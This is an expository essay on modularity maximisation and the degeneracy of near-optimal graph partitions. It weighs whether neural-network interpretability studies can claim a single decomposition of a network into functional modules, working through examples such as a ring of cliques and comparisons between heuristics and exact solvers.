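# Near-equal modularity partitions and whether a neural network has one decomposition into functional modules

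## Graphs, partitions and the modularity score

Modularity maximisation divides a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), into groups whose members connect more to one another than to the rest of the graph. Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced the modularity score in 2004, and the most widely used algorithms for finding groups in network data are now based on it. People have applied these algorithms to genes, websites and telephone calls.

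More recently, some researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have applied the method or a similar one to the networks themselves. They hope that a network with billions of parameters will divide into a manageable number of functional modules, groups of components that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. Some of these studies report a single division. How the score behaves largely determines whether the network really has a single division or whether a quite different one would have scored almost as well.

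### Drawing a neural network as a graph

A neural network is made of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce its output, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights in these sums. To represent the network as a graph, a researcher chooses which kind of unit to use as nodes and which number to use as the edge weight between each pair of units.

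Researchers have to choose the nodes and the edge weights, because the network doesn't determine either. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses neurons of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as nodes. Each edge weight measures how much more often two neurons both mattered on the same prompt than their separate frequencies would predict. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) uses attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, as nodes. It has two alternative sets of edge weights, one structural and one based on how similarly the heads behave.

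A unit can be a learned feature rather than a part the network's designers specified. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations in other terms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues describe an encoder that turns the activation vector $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x) = \sigma(W^{enc}x + b^{enc})$, and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation of $x$ as $W^{dec}f(x) + b^{dec}$. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and lists with many active entries, so most entries are zero on any given input. Each entry has its own column in $W^{dec}$, which is a direction in the space of activations called a sparse autoencoder feature.

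Researchers can test what a unit contributes by ablating it, which means removing it or setting it to zero, and observing how the output changes. After the words "Diagnostic services play an", Llama-3.1-8B's top prediction for the next word is "essential". When Shilov and colleagues ablated six neurons spread over six layers, the top prediction became "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an".

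### What the score measures

A partition assigns every node to exactly one group. Even small graphs have a great many: six nodes allow 203 partitions, and the count grows faster than exponentially as nodes are added. Modularity gives each partition a number. In the notation of Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, it is

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl[\,e_i/m - (d_i/2m)^2\,\bigr]$$

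Here $k$ is the number of groups and $m$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. For group $i$, $e_i$ is the number of edges with both ends inside the group, and $d_i$ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes, where a node's degree is the number of edges that touch it. The first term is therefore the share of all edges that fall inside the group.

The second term comes from a null model, a randomised graph used as a baseline. The graph is made by cutting every edge in the middle and joining the loose ends in pairs at random, so every node keeps its degree. There are $2m$ loose ends, of which group $i$ holds $d_i$, so a random edge has both ends in the group with probability close to $(d_i/2m)^2$. Q is the observed share of edges inside groups minus the share expected in the randomised graph.

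McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, call the two parts the edge contribution and the degree tax. Putting every node in one group captures every edge, but the degree tax is then exactly 1. Splitting the graph into tiny groups lowers the tax but leaves most edges running between groups, where they don't count toward the score. With $k$ groups, the score cannot exceed $1 - 1/k$.

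Take two triangles, one with corners a, b, c and the other with corners d, e, f, and join them by a single edge from c to d. There are seven edges. The obvious partition has one group per triangle. Each group contains three edges, and its degrees add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.357$$

A single group holding all six nodes scores $7/7 - (14/14)^2 = 0$. Of all 203 possible partitions, the split into two triangles scores highest by a wide margin. The runners-up, which keep one triangle whole and put the other's joining corner in a group of its own, score only 0.194. The best partition of this small graph has no close rival, but this is rarely true of larger graphs.

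For weighted graphs, the same formula works with sums of edge weights in place of counts. Many researchers multiply the second term by a resolution parameter, $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ penalizes large groups more heavily, which yields more and smaller groups. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the original score, but that choice is a convention rather than a value derived from the graph.

### Searching for a high score

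Checking every partition is infeasible beyond a few dozen nodes, and a fast exact method probably doesn't exist. Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* that the problem is NP-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the best partition of every graph in a time that grows only polynomially with the graph's size. They started from a problem already known to be hard, dividing a list of whole numbers into sets with equal sums. They turned each list into a graph that reaches a certain Q only if the list can be divided this way, so a fast method for maximising modularity would also solve the number problem quickly. In practice, people use heuristics, which search for a high score but are not guaranteed to find the highest.

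*Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Louvain algorithm, which starts with each node in its own group. It visits the nodes in turn and moves each into whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most, until no single move raises Q. It then collapses every group into one node and repeats the procedure on the smaller graph. It processed 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. Its output depends on the order in which it visits the nodes. Blondel and colleagues reported that the order had little effect on Q in preliminary tests, but this leaves open whether the groups were the same.

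Louvain can produce groups that are internally disconnected, as Traag, Waltman and van Eck showed in *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018). A node may be the only link between two parts of its group, and when the algorithm moves that node elsewhere, the two parts can stay grouped together with no link between them. In their experiments, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected. Their Leiden algorithm adds a refinement step before each collapse, which can split a group into well-connected parts. This step chooses at random among mergers that raise the score, with larger gains more likely to be chosen. Leiden guarantees connected groups but not the maximum score. On one network of 317,080 nodes, its best score was 0.8387, against 0.8262 for Louvain.

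Simulated annealing is slower and less greedy. As Good and colleagues ran it, the search starts from a random partition and repeatedly proposes a random change, such as moving a node, merging two groups or splitting one. It keeps any change that raises Q and accepts a change that lowers Q by $|\Delta Q|$ with probability $e^{-|\Delta Q|/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the search proceeds. Early on, the search can therefore leave a mediocre local maximum and try another, while later it rarely accepts a change that lowers Q. The method is too slow for very large graphs but useful for collecting a varied sample of high-scoring partitions.

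### How far apart two partitions are

If two runs return two partitions, a researcher needs some way of measuring how much they differ. A common choice is variation of information, the amount of information in each partition that the other does not give. For partitions $C$ and $C'$ of the same $n$ nodes,

$$VI(C, C') = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\log\left(\frac{n_{ij}^2}{n_i\,n_j}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the size of group $i$ in $C$, $n_j$ the size of group $j$ in $C'$, and $n_{ij}$ the number of nodes the two groups share. Identical partitions are at distance zero, and the greatest possible distance is $\log n$.

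In the two-triangle example, with logarithms to base 2, the distance between the obvious split and the single all-inclusive group is exactly 1 bit, because someone who knows only that all six nodes are together needs one yes-or-no answer per node to recover the split. Putting corner c in its own group gives a partition 0.46 bits from the obvious split. Moving c into the other triangle's group gives a distance of exactly 1 bit, the same as merging everything. Good and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is unintuitive and warn against comparing distances between networks of different sizes. They use the measure only to compare partitions of the same network.

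### Three claims that a partition can seem to support

Readers who see a published partition with a high Q may conclude that the network is more modular than expected by chance, that this partition gives its modules, and that those modules are functional. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one could be true without the others.

A network can have a high Q without being more modular than chance, because the random baseline that the formula subtracts is right only for a partition fixed in advance. An algorithm searches through an enormous number of partitions and keeps the best, and even a purely random graph has some partition that scores well by chance. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* demonstrates this effect numerically and analytically. McDiarmid and Skerman collect sharper results for graphs in which every possible edge appears independently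 with the same probability. If the average degree is $d$, the best Q is typically of the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ and stays below $3.06/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.31 when $d$ is 100. When $d$ is around 1 or less, the graph breaks into small pieces and the best Q approaches 1.

High modularity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for significant group structure, as *Robustness of community structure in networks* (2007) notes. The fair comparison is between the best score found in the real network and the best scores the same search finds in randomised networks. Comparing the chosen partition with random partitions of the same graph is too weak a test, because a partition that assigns nodes to groups at random has an expected Q below zero in any graph, and almost any partition an algorithm returns will score higher.

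Even if the network passes that test, it does not follow that the reported partition gives its modules, because the best score is much more stable than the partition that attains it. McDiarmid and Skerman show that deleting one edge from a graph of $m$ edges changes the best score by less than $2/m$, which is tiny in a large graph, but the best partition can change abruptly. For example, their theorem implies that if the two joined triangles form a separate piece of a larger graph with 25 edges in total, every optimal partition puts both triangles in the same module. If the edge from c to d is deleted, every optimal partition separates them, so if that edge was a measurement error, the error determined the modules. The problem can also arise without errors, since Good and colleagues found that there are typically a vast number of structurally different partitions with modularity scores close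 to the maximum.

Q is calculated only from edges and degrees, so it can't show whether the modules are functional. The groups may correspond to functions if the edge weights happen to reflect function. Outside neural networks, *Community detection in networks* (2014) compares groups found from connections alone with known classes of nodes across a collection of datasets, and its results cast doubt on using such groups to infer the nodes' hidden attributes.

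Ablation is the direct test of whether a group of neurons in a neural network is a functional module. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) borrow the standard of double dissociation from neuroscience, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. Being active together during a task is not enough for a group of neurons to meet this standard. A group that does meet it can be called functional, but a different, overlapping group might meet it too.

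### What a canonical decomposition would require

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that it has no alternatives, leaves nothing out and contains no unit that breaks down further. The natural counterpart for a division into modules is that the network determines it, not the analyst's choices. This condition is demanding, but one can test it by varying those choices and checking whether the same modules appear.

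The easiest check is to rerun the algorithm with a different random seed or node order. If a network has a canonical decomposition, the reruns should return it, give or take a few nodes. Agreement between reruns is weak evidence on its own, because a deterministic algorithm returns the same partition every time, however many other partitions score nearly as well. Good and colleagues advise particular caution with such algorithms for this reason. A better test uses several search methods and measures the distances between all the partitions they find.

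The modules should also persist under reasonable changes to the score and the graph, though a sufficiently perverse edge weight will break any partition. Nobody has a principled argument for one exact value of $\gamma$, and there is often more than one defensible way to weight the connection between two units. Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden at six resolutions, because they held that no single one suits every mechanism, and pooled the results. The pooled groups overlap, so they form a catalogue of candidates rather than a partition. The study's causal tests can be informative without a canonical decomposition.

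Stability under the choice of units is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Saha and colleagues argue that a network's computations can separate cleanly along directions that mix many neurons, even where no set of individual neurons separates them. A partition of the neurons would then miss the modules, however high its score. The requirement is also awkward to test, because variation of information compares two partitions of the same nodes, so it cannot compare a partition of neurons with a partition of sparse autoencoder features. A researcher would first have to map one kind of unit onto the other, or compare the groups by how ablating each one changes the network's output.

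## Why many different partitions score almost the same

When a graph has many groups, merging two that have little to do with each other barely lowers the modularity, Q. There are a great many ways to make such a merger, so many different partitions score almost the same. Good and colleagues quantified this using only the definition of Q.

### The cost of merging two groups

Take any partition and merge groups $i$ and $j$, with $e_{ij}$ edges running between them. Those edges now fall inside a group, so the edge contribution rises by $e_{ij}/m$. The degree tax on the two groups was $(d_i/2m)^2 + (d_j/2m)^2$ and becomes $((d_i+d_j)/2m)^2$, which is larger by $d_id_j/2m^2$. No other group has changed, so the change in the score is

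$$\Delta Q = \frac{e_{ij}}{m} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m^2}$$

For the two joined triangles this gives 1/7 − 49/98 ≈ −0.357, so merging them throws away the entire score.

If $k$ groups have the same total degree, each has $d = 2m/k$ and the second term is $2/k^2$. The first term can't be negative, so merging two of the groups lowers modularity by at most $2/k^2$, which is 0.125 for four groups, 0.005 for 20 and 0.0002 for 100.

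Even when the groups differ in size, the second term averages at most $2/k^2$ over all pairs of groups, so every partition into $k$ groups has at least one merger that lowers Q by no more than that. A very high score therefore guarantees a near-tie. Since Q cannot exceed $1 - 1/k$, a partition that scores 0.95 must have at least 20 groups, and some pair of them can be merged while keeping the score at or above 0.945. Having many structurally different solutions with nearly equal scores is usually called degeneracy, and Clauset (2010), in *The Trouble with Community Detection*, summarized the result as "more modular = more degenerate".

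### How many partitions compete

There can be too many close rivals for a researcher to list. Suppose the $k$ groups form a string, with a single edge between each group and the next. Each of the $k-1$ connecting edges can be kept, which merges the groups on either side, or cut, which separates them. This gives $2^{k-1}$ ways to combine neighbouring groups, or 524,288 for 20 groups.

At the other extreme, every group has edges to every other, so any way of merging the groups is a candidate. The number of ways to merge $k$ groups is the $k$-th Bell number, which grows faster than exponentially and is about 52 trillion for 20 groups. Real graphs fall between the string and this extreme.

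Of these partitions, only those that make small mergers score close to the partition with no mergers. Combining $s$ of the $k$ equal groups into one raises the degree term that modularity subtracts by $s(s-1)/k^2$, so combining all 20 would raise it by 0.95. A string of 20 groups still allows 10,946 partitions in which each group either stands alone or pairs with a neighbour. If the groups have roughly equal degrees, none of these scores more than about 0.05 below the partition with no mergers.

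The abundance of high-scoring partitions also explains why quite different search methods all seem to work. Maximising Q is hard in the worst case, but Good and colleagues point out that finding a high-scoring partition is easy when exponentially many exist. This abundance would also explain why Blondel and colleagues found that node order has only a small effect on Louvain's score.

### The resolution limit

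The merge formula can also come out positive, and then the partition with the highest score is itself a lumped one. This happens when

$$e_{ij} > \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of edges between the two groups under the null model. If the graph grows while the groups stay the same size, $m$ rises and this number eventually falls below one. A single edge between the groups is then more than expected, so merging them raises Q.

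Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, derived the size below which separate groups get merged. If two groups in a graph with $m$ edges have $l$ internal edges each, one edge between them and one edge from each to the rest of the graph, then each has degree $2l + 2$, and merging them raises the score when $l + 1 < \sqrt{m/2}$. In a graph with a million edges, the threshold is about 707. Two 38-node cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other) have 703 internal edges each, so the best partition combines them even though only one edge connects them. Groups with more outgoing edges can be merged at much larger sizes, up to about a quarter of all the edges in the graph.

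The example in the previous section, in which one edge decided whether two triangles belonged together, is a case of a related theorem. McDiarmid and Skerman show that if a connected piece of a graph has no edges to the rest and contains fewer than $\sqrt{2m}$ edges, every optimal partition keeps it whole. This is because splitting a piece with $e$ edges into $r$ parts cuts at least $r - 1$ edges, which lowers the fraction of edges inside parts by at least $(r-1)/m$. The split reduces the degree tax by at most $\frac{r-1}{r}\cdot\frac{e^2}{m^2}$. This reduction is smaller than the loss whenever $e^2 < rm$, which holds here because $e^2 < 2m$ and $r$ is at least 2.

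Near-ties remain a problem even if we define the best partition as the one with the highest Q and disregard our intuitions about cliques. That definition would remove the resolution limit as an objection, but a merger that raises or lowers Q by 0.0003 still leaves two partitions with almost the same score.

### A ring of 24 cliques

The main worked example that Good and colleagues give is a ring of 24 cliques with five nodes each and a single edge between neighbouring cliques. Each clique has 10 internal edges, and there are 24 connecting edges, so $m = 264$. The degrees in a clique add up to 2 × 10 + 2 = 22. With one group per clique,

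$$Q = 24\left[\frac{10}{264} - \left(\frac{22}{528}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.8674$$

Pairing each clique with a neighbour gives 12 groups, each with 21 internal edges and degree 44:

$$Q = 12\left[\frac{21}{264} - \left(\frac{44}{528}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.8712$$

Grouping the cliques in pairs scores higher than keeping them separate, so the resolution limit applies, but only just. Merging two cliques adds 1/264 − 2/24² ≈ 0.0003 to the score. Adding a third clique to a pair would lower the score by about 0.0032, so merging stops at pairs.

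There are two ways to pair up the whole ring, and they give the two best partitions. One puts clique 1 with clique 2, clique 3 with clique 4 and so on. The other shifts every pair along by one, so that clique 2 goes with clique 3 and clique 24 with clique 1. The two pairings have exactly the same score but no groups in common. Every group in either pairing splits evenly between two groups of the other, so the variation of information between them is 2 bits. Each is only 1 bit from the partition with one group per clique, which is the one most people would draw by eye.

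Many more partitions score just below these two. Each pairs some adjacent cliques and leaves the rest single, which is equivalent to choosing a set of connecting edges in which no two touch the same clique. On a ring of 24 cliques, there are $\frac{24}{24-p}\binom{24-p}{p}$ ways to choose $p$ such edges, and each resulting partition scores 0.8674 plus $p$ times the gain from one merger.

| Pairs | Single cliques | Number of partitions | Q |
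|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1 | 0.8674 |
| 4 | 16 | 5,814 | 0.8687 |
| 7 | 10 | 27,456 | 0.8696 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,716 | 0.8706 |
| 11 | 2 | 144 | 0.8709 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 0.8712 |

Summing over $p$ from 0 to 12 gives 103,682 partitions, all scoring between 0.8674 and 0.8712. This count leaves out partitions with larger groups, some of which also score in that range. For example, a partition with one triple, ten pairs and one single clique scores 0.8677. If the ring had 22 cliques instead of 24, a merger would not change the score at all, and 39,603 partitions would tie for the highest score.

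Exact ties like these depend on symmetry, which real graphs mostly lack, but a little symmetry is enough. In a seven-node example from *Partition Space Maps for Community Detection* (2026), two of the 877 possible partitions tie exactly at 0.3672 and differ only in where they put one node. Placing a seventh node in the middle of the bridge between the two triangles and assigning it to either one gives the same score. Massen and Doye, in *Thermodynamics of Community Structure*, describe a larger case, a regular lattice of 225 nodes that has no real groups. Its best partition scores 0.652, and sliding all the group boundaries along by one node gives a different partition with the same score.

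Irregularities in a network break exact ties between partitions but leave near-ties. Morea (2026), in *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection*, added bridging nodes and random edges to a ring of 50 cliques. Morea reran Louvain until new partitions had become rare, locked the nodes that the runs consistently grouped together, and then systematically tried placements of the remaining nodes. This method found many high-scoring partitions that the reruns had missed, and it could also find a partition that scored higher than any from the reruns. So even after many runs produce nothing new, they may have missed some of the top partitions, including the best one.

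### Hierarchical, dense and weighted graphs

In many graphs the groups divide into subgroups, and this makes the ties closer. Suppose that group $i$ consists of subgroups $a$ and $b$, and group $j$ of subgroups $c$ and $d$. Swap partners, so that $a$ goes with $c$ and $b$ with $d$. Applying the merge formula four times gives

$$\Delta Q = \frac{(e_{ac}+e_{bd})-(e_{ab}+e_{cd})}{m} - \frac{(d_a-d_d)(d_c-d_b)}{2m^2}$$

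Both terms in this expression are differences. The second nearly vanishes if the subgroups have similar degrees, and the first is small whenever $a$ has almost as many edges to $c$ as to $b$. In a graph of 10,000 edges, if each original pair shares 30 edges and each new pair shares 25, the swap lowers modularity by 0.001. Yet the resulting partition is far from the original. If all four subgroups are the same size, the swap moves the partition four times as far, in variation of information, as splitting one of the two groups in half would.

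In a hierarchical network, partitions at different levels can also score about the same. Good and colleagues studied a model with 256 nodes in a balanced binary tree, where two nodes are more likely to share an edge the lower in the tree their branches meet. Their formula for the average score of a partition into $2^h$ equal groups is $1 - h/8 - 2^{-h}$, which is exactly 0.5 for both four and eight groups. When they sampled high-scoring partitions of graphs from this model, nearly all of them mixed subgroups from different levels. In a sense, a hierarchy has no correct partition, because a single partition can't show all its levels at once.

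Dense graphs have more near-ties for a simpler reason, which is that each group has more possible partners. Suppose each clique in the ring of 24 spreads its two outside edges evenly over the other 23, so every pair of cliques is connected with weight 2/23. The total weights haven't changed, and one group per clique still scores 0.8674. A merger now loses 0.0031 instead of gaining 0.0003, so the resolution limit no longer applies. But each clique can now pair with any of the other 23, so there are about 17.5 trillion ways to leave cliques single or pair them, and all of them score within 0.038 of the best. Researchers get a dense graph like this from a neural network whenever they compute a similarity for every pair of units and keep the weak ones.

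Real-valued edge weights make exact ties unlikely, so one partition will usually have the highest score, but its lead may be smaller than the error in the weights. Morea rounded the edge weights of a collaboration network to two decimal places and to three. Many distinct partitions tied for the top score at two decimals, and the third decimal split some of these ties into a strict ranking, which is meaningless if that decimal is noise.

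### What the resolution parameter can fix

Multiplying the degree term by a resolution parameter $\gamma$ makes the change in modularity from merging modules $i$ and $j$ equal to $e_{ij}/m - \gamma d_i d_j/2m^2$. Raising $\gamma$ reduces the gain from every merger, so it can overcome the resolution limit in a particular graph. For the ring of 24 cliques, a formula in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) gives a threshold of about 1.09, above which separate cliques score higher than merged pairs.

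Near-ties are harder to remove. Just above the threshold, a merger barely lowers modularity, and even at $\gamma = 2$ it lowers the ring's modularity by only 0.0032. Lowering $\gamma$ below 1 makes the problem worse, at least in graphs where merging already lowered modularity only slightly. Good and colleagues conclude that a higher $\gamma$ reduces the problem somewhat, but that for any fixed value many graphs have severe degeneracy.

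Raising $\gamma$ can also break up large groups before it separates small ones. The 2011 note *An upper bound on community size in scalable community detection* gives the example of a graph with one clique of 16 nodes and four cliques of four. At $\gamma = 1$, the best partition keeps the large clique whole but groups the four small ones together. At $\gamma = 1.5$, the small cliques are still together, but the large one has split into 16 single nodes. The small cliques separate only at $\gamma = 2$. The merge formula, applied to single nodes, explains why the large clique splits. Two nodes in a large clique share one edge, but both have high degrees, so the penalty for grouping them soon outweighs the edge as $\gamma$ rises.

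Lancichinetti and Fortunato show that this conflict can be impossible to resolve. The score merges small cliques when $\gamma$ is below one value, and splits large groups whose internal edges are random when $\gamma$ is above another. In some graphs the second value is lower than the first, so no $\gamma$ avoids both errors. They tested the method on artificial graphs of 10,000 nodes with built-in groups of between 10 and 1,000 nodes. At every value of $\gamma$, the best partition they found misplaced at least 10% of the nodes. These partitions scored higher than the built-in ones, so the errors came from the score and not from the search. Another method, Infomap, recovered the groups correctly in comparable graphs with the same range of group sizes.

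A researcher still has to choose $\gamma$. Good and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to pick the right value without already having a definition of a true module, which the score was supposed to provide.

### The objection that the score has a clear peak

Massen and Doye were more optimistic about at least some networks. They sampled partitions at random, with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature. At high temperatures nearly all partitions are equally likely, and as $T$ falls the sample concentrates on those with high scores. For a metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli*, reduced to 304 nodes, a single partition dominated the sample at low temperatures. They took this to mean that the groups were unique and therefore significant.

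Good and colleagues read Massen and Doye as arguing that modularity in real networks with modular structure tends to have a strong peak around the best partition. They reply that the peak is strong only relative to the space of all partitions. The ring of 24 cliques has 120 nodes, which allow roughly $10^{145}$ partitions, and almost all of these score badly. The 103,682 partitions in the narrow band of top scores make up about one in $10^{140}$ of the total, so the band looks like a sharp peak. But a researcher who wants to know which groups the graph has is choosing among the partitions inside that band.

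The reply is right about the counting, but the low-temperature result has to be addressed separately. As $T$ approaches zero, the weighting magnifies any difference in score without limit, so the partition with the highest score eventually dominates, however small its lead. Dominance at the lowest temperatures shows only that there is no exact tie. On the ring, the 144 partitions with eleven pairs collectively outweigh the two best until $T$ drops below about 0.00007.

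In Massen and Doye's random graphs, too, one partition dominated at the lowest temperatures, but at somewhat higher temperatures the sample contained many competing partitions. They treated that spread as a sign that the groups were not robust. The temperature at which the alternatives disappear is therefore more informative than the fact that they disappear. On this reading, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both recommend looking at many partitions instead of only the best.

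### Where near-ties are mild

The argument is weaker for small graphs. Good and colleagues say that modularity maximisation is likely to perform well if a network is relatively small and has only a few groups, with no hierarchy or overlap among them. With four equal and well-separated groups, there are only 15 ways to combine them, and merging any two lowers modularity by nearly 0.125. In Massen and Doye's simplest test graphs, which had four groups of 32 nodes, the only alternatives that appeared in appreciable numbers when every edge fell inside a group were small variations on the correct partition.

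Bhamidi, Gamarnik and colleagues (2026), in *The stochastic block model has the overlap graph property for modularity*, proved a version of this for random graphs with built-in groups. In their model there are $k$ groups of equal size. Two nodes in the same group have an edge with probability $p$, and two nodes in different groups with a lower probability $q$. Merging two of the groups then loses about

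$$\frac{2}{k^2}\cdot\frac{p-q}{p+(k-1)q}$$

This is $2/k^2$, reduced to allow for the edges between groups. They showed that if the graph is large and its average degree is high enough, then with high probability any partition into $k$ groups that comes closer to the maximum than this nearly matches the built-in one. With four groups, such a partition misplaces at most about one node in twelve.

This is less reassuring when $k$ is large. If $p$ is nine times $q$, the margin is 0.083 for four groups, which a researcher would be unlikely to miss. For 20 groups it is only 0.0014, and there are 190 different pairs to merge. The theorem also assumes that the number of groups stays fixed as the graph grows, but a researcher who builds a larger graph from a larger network may well find more groups in it.

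Even with few groups, the search can go wrong. Bhamidi and colleagues call a partition that merges two of the built-in groups a decoy. An algorithm that moves a few nodes at a time must pass through partitions that score lower than the decoy to reach the correct one. Bhamidi and colleagues proved that with three or more groups, a simulated-annealing-type search that starts from a decoy and runs at a fixed low temperature takes time that grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Louvain and Leiden also move whole groups at once, partly to avoid such traps. With only a few groups, rerunning the search from different starting points is a useful check because a decoy scores visibly lower than the correct partition.

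## How much near-optimal partitions disagree in real networks

Near-ties would matter little if the tied partitions differed on only a few nodes. In the ring of cliques they differ much more, but the ring is an artificial graph. Studies of real networks have found both small and large disagreements, depending partly on how the researchers collected their partitions.

### Sampling a metabolic network

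Good and colleagues made their main measurements on the metabolic network of the syphilis bacterium, *Treponema pallidum*. The nodes of a metabolic network are chemical compounds in a cell, and the edges are reactions that convert one compound into another. The part they analysed has 482 nodes and 1,223 edges.

The partitions came from two versions of simulated annealing. One could only move single nodes. The other could also merge two groups, or split a group along the line that cut the fewest edges. A random split would nearly always lower Q, so the search would have rejected it.

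A quarter of the runs continued until they very probably reached a local optimum, a partition that no single allowed move can improve. The rest stopped at a random step, so the sample also included lower-scoring partitions nearby. Good and colleagues took one partition from each run, 1,199 in all. They mapped these by distance and score and found a broad, rugged region of high scores with no clear peak. Maps for the networks of two other bacteria, with 354 and 300 nodes, looked much the same.

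### Where the disagreement lies

Many researchers care mainly about the largest groups, so agreement on those would be enough for them. To test for this, Good and colleagues kept the largest few groups in each local optimum, merged all the others into one, and recalculated the average variation of information between pairs of partitions. If the disagreement were mostly about small groups, merging those groups should have removed most of it.

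Keeping only the nine largest groups reduced the average distance between partitions by just 0.05%, compared with 13% in a random graph with the same degrees. The distance did not fall below half of its original value until only the two largest groups were left, so almost half of the disagreement was about which nodes belonged to those two groups. The pattern was the same in the other two bacteria and with a different measure of distance, which counts the pairs of nodes that one partition puts together and the other separates.

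Some of this is due to the distance measure. Splitting a group in half moves a partition by a distance proportional to the group's size, so disagreements about large groups count for more. The test also changes nothing in a partition with nine groups or fewer, but Good and colleagues report that such partitions were too rare to explain the result.

They also conclude that the random graph's partitions agree more about the largest groups than the real network's do. This doesn't follow from the percentages alone, because each percentage is a share of its own graph's total disagreement. If the random graph's partitions differ much more overall, they could disagree more about groups of every size.

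### What reruns of one algorithm miss

Good and colleagues then compared 301 distinct partitions from the Louvain algorithm with 292 local optima from the single-node version of annealing and 200 from the version with merges and splits. All three sets had very high scores but hardly overlapped. Even the two versions of annealing, which differ only in the moves they allow, produced different partitions.

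The Louvain partitions were also more alike than the annealing partitions. For each partition, Good and colleagues calculated the mean module density, which is the number of edges inside a group divided by its number of nodes, averaged over the groups. It had a mean of 1.520 and a standard deviation of 0.095 across the Louvain partitions, compared with 1.421 and 0.223 across the annealing partitions. Someone who reran only Louvain would therefore have reported a density about 7% higher than the annealing figure and been too confident in it.

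Some of the extra spread may come from weaker partitions, because the annealing sample contains whatever local optima the search reached, with no stated cutoff on Q. Good and colleagues acknowledge that the sample isn't fully unbiased. But weaker partitions don't easily explain the lack of overlap, since scores were high in all three sets. Agreement between Louvain reruns is therefore good evidence that Louvain is consistent on a network, but only weak evidence that no other division scores as well.

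### Comparison with the exact optimum

Sampling doesn't reveal how far a partition is from the best one, but for small networks, researchers can find the best partition and prove that nothing scores higher. Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda (2023), in *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition*, did this for 60 real networks, none with more than 2,812 edges, and 20 random graphs. They gave each pair of nodes a variable that was 0 if the two were in the same group and 1 if they were not. Constraints ensured that if two nodes were each grouped with a third, they were also grouped with each other. A standard solver then found the assignment with the highest Q.

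They compared eight heuristics with these exact solutions, measuring similarity by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for partitions that agree no more than chance. The table gives each heuristic's success rate over all 80 networks and its result on one of them, a graph of the friendships among one Facebook user's friends.

| Method | Networks where it found a best partition | Q on the Facebook network | Groups | Similarity to the best partition |
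|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 100% | 0.7157714 | 28 | 1 |
| Combo | 55% | 0.7157709 | 13 | 0.949 |
| Leicht–Newman | 36.2% | 0.7139 | 28 | 0.971 |
| Leiden | 36.2% | 0.7082 | 32 | 0.908 |
| Louvain | 18.7% | 0.7087 | 29 | 0.920 |
| Clauset–Newman–Moore | 5% | 0.6971 | 30 | 0.829 |
| EdMot | 2.5% | 0.4902 | 53 | 0.651 |
| Paris | 1.2% | 0.0338 | 20 | 0.363 |
| Belief | 0% | 0.4566 | 3 | 0.786 |

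The average success rate was 19.4%, but this includes some methods that barely maximise modularity. Belief, for example, looks for a consensus among high-scoring partitions, and its output had a negative Q on 45 of the 80 networks. The figures for Leiden and Louvain matter more, because most people use one of these two.

On the Facebook network, Combo's partition scores only 0.0000005 less than the best partition but has 13 groups instead of 28. Since the two are still very similar overall, most of the extra groups are probably small. The Leicht–Newman partition scores lower than Combo's but is closer to the best partition, so among high-scoring partitions, a higher score doesn't always mean a closer match to the best one.

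Across the 80 networks, every heuristic except Combo returned many partitions whose similarity to the optimal partition was below 0.6. Even some partitions that scored within 5% of the maximum had similarities well below 1. Aref and colleagues describe near-optimal partitions as "disproportionately dissimilar" to the optimum, meaning that the percentage lost in similarity usually exceeds the percentage lost in score. This comparison is loose because a 5% loss in similarity isn't equivalent to a 5% loss in score, but the low similarities still show that a near-optimal partition can differ substantially from the optimal one.

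Two of the same researchers, Aref and Mostajabdaveh (2023), extended the work to 104 networks in *Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms*. They kept 54 of the real networks and replaced the random graphs with 50 artificial ones that have built-in groups. The average success rate of the eight heuristics rose to 43.9%, and Combo's rose to 90.4%, probably in large part because the new graphs are easier. Two further measures of similarity showed the same pattern as the first.

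Ansótegui, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Verifying Optimal Community Structure in Complex Networks*, tested a better heuristic, VieClus, which repeatedly combines pairs of good partitions and improves the result. It reached the maximum score on all 155 networks, including 103 of the previous 104, in less than 25 seconds each. The low success rates therefore reflect the particular heuristics Aref's group tested. All 155 networks are small enough for an exact solver to finish within 48 hours, so VieClus's performance on larger ones is unknown.

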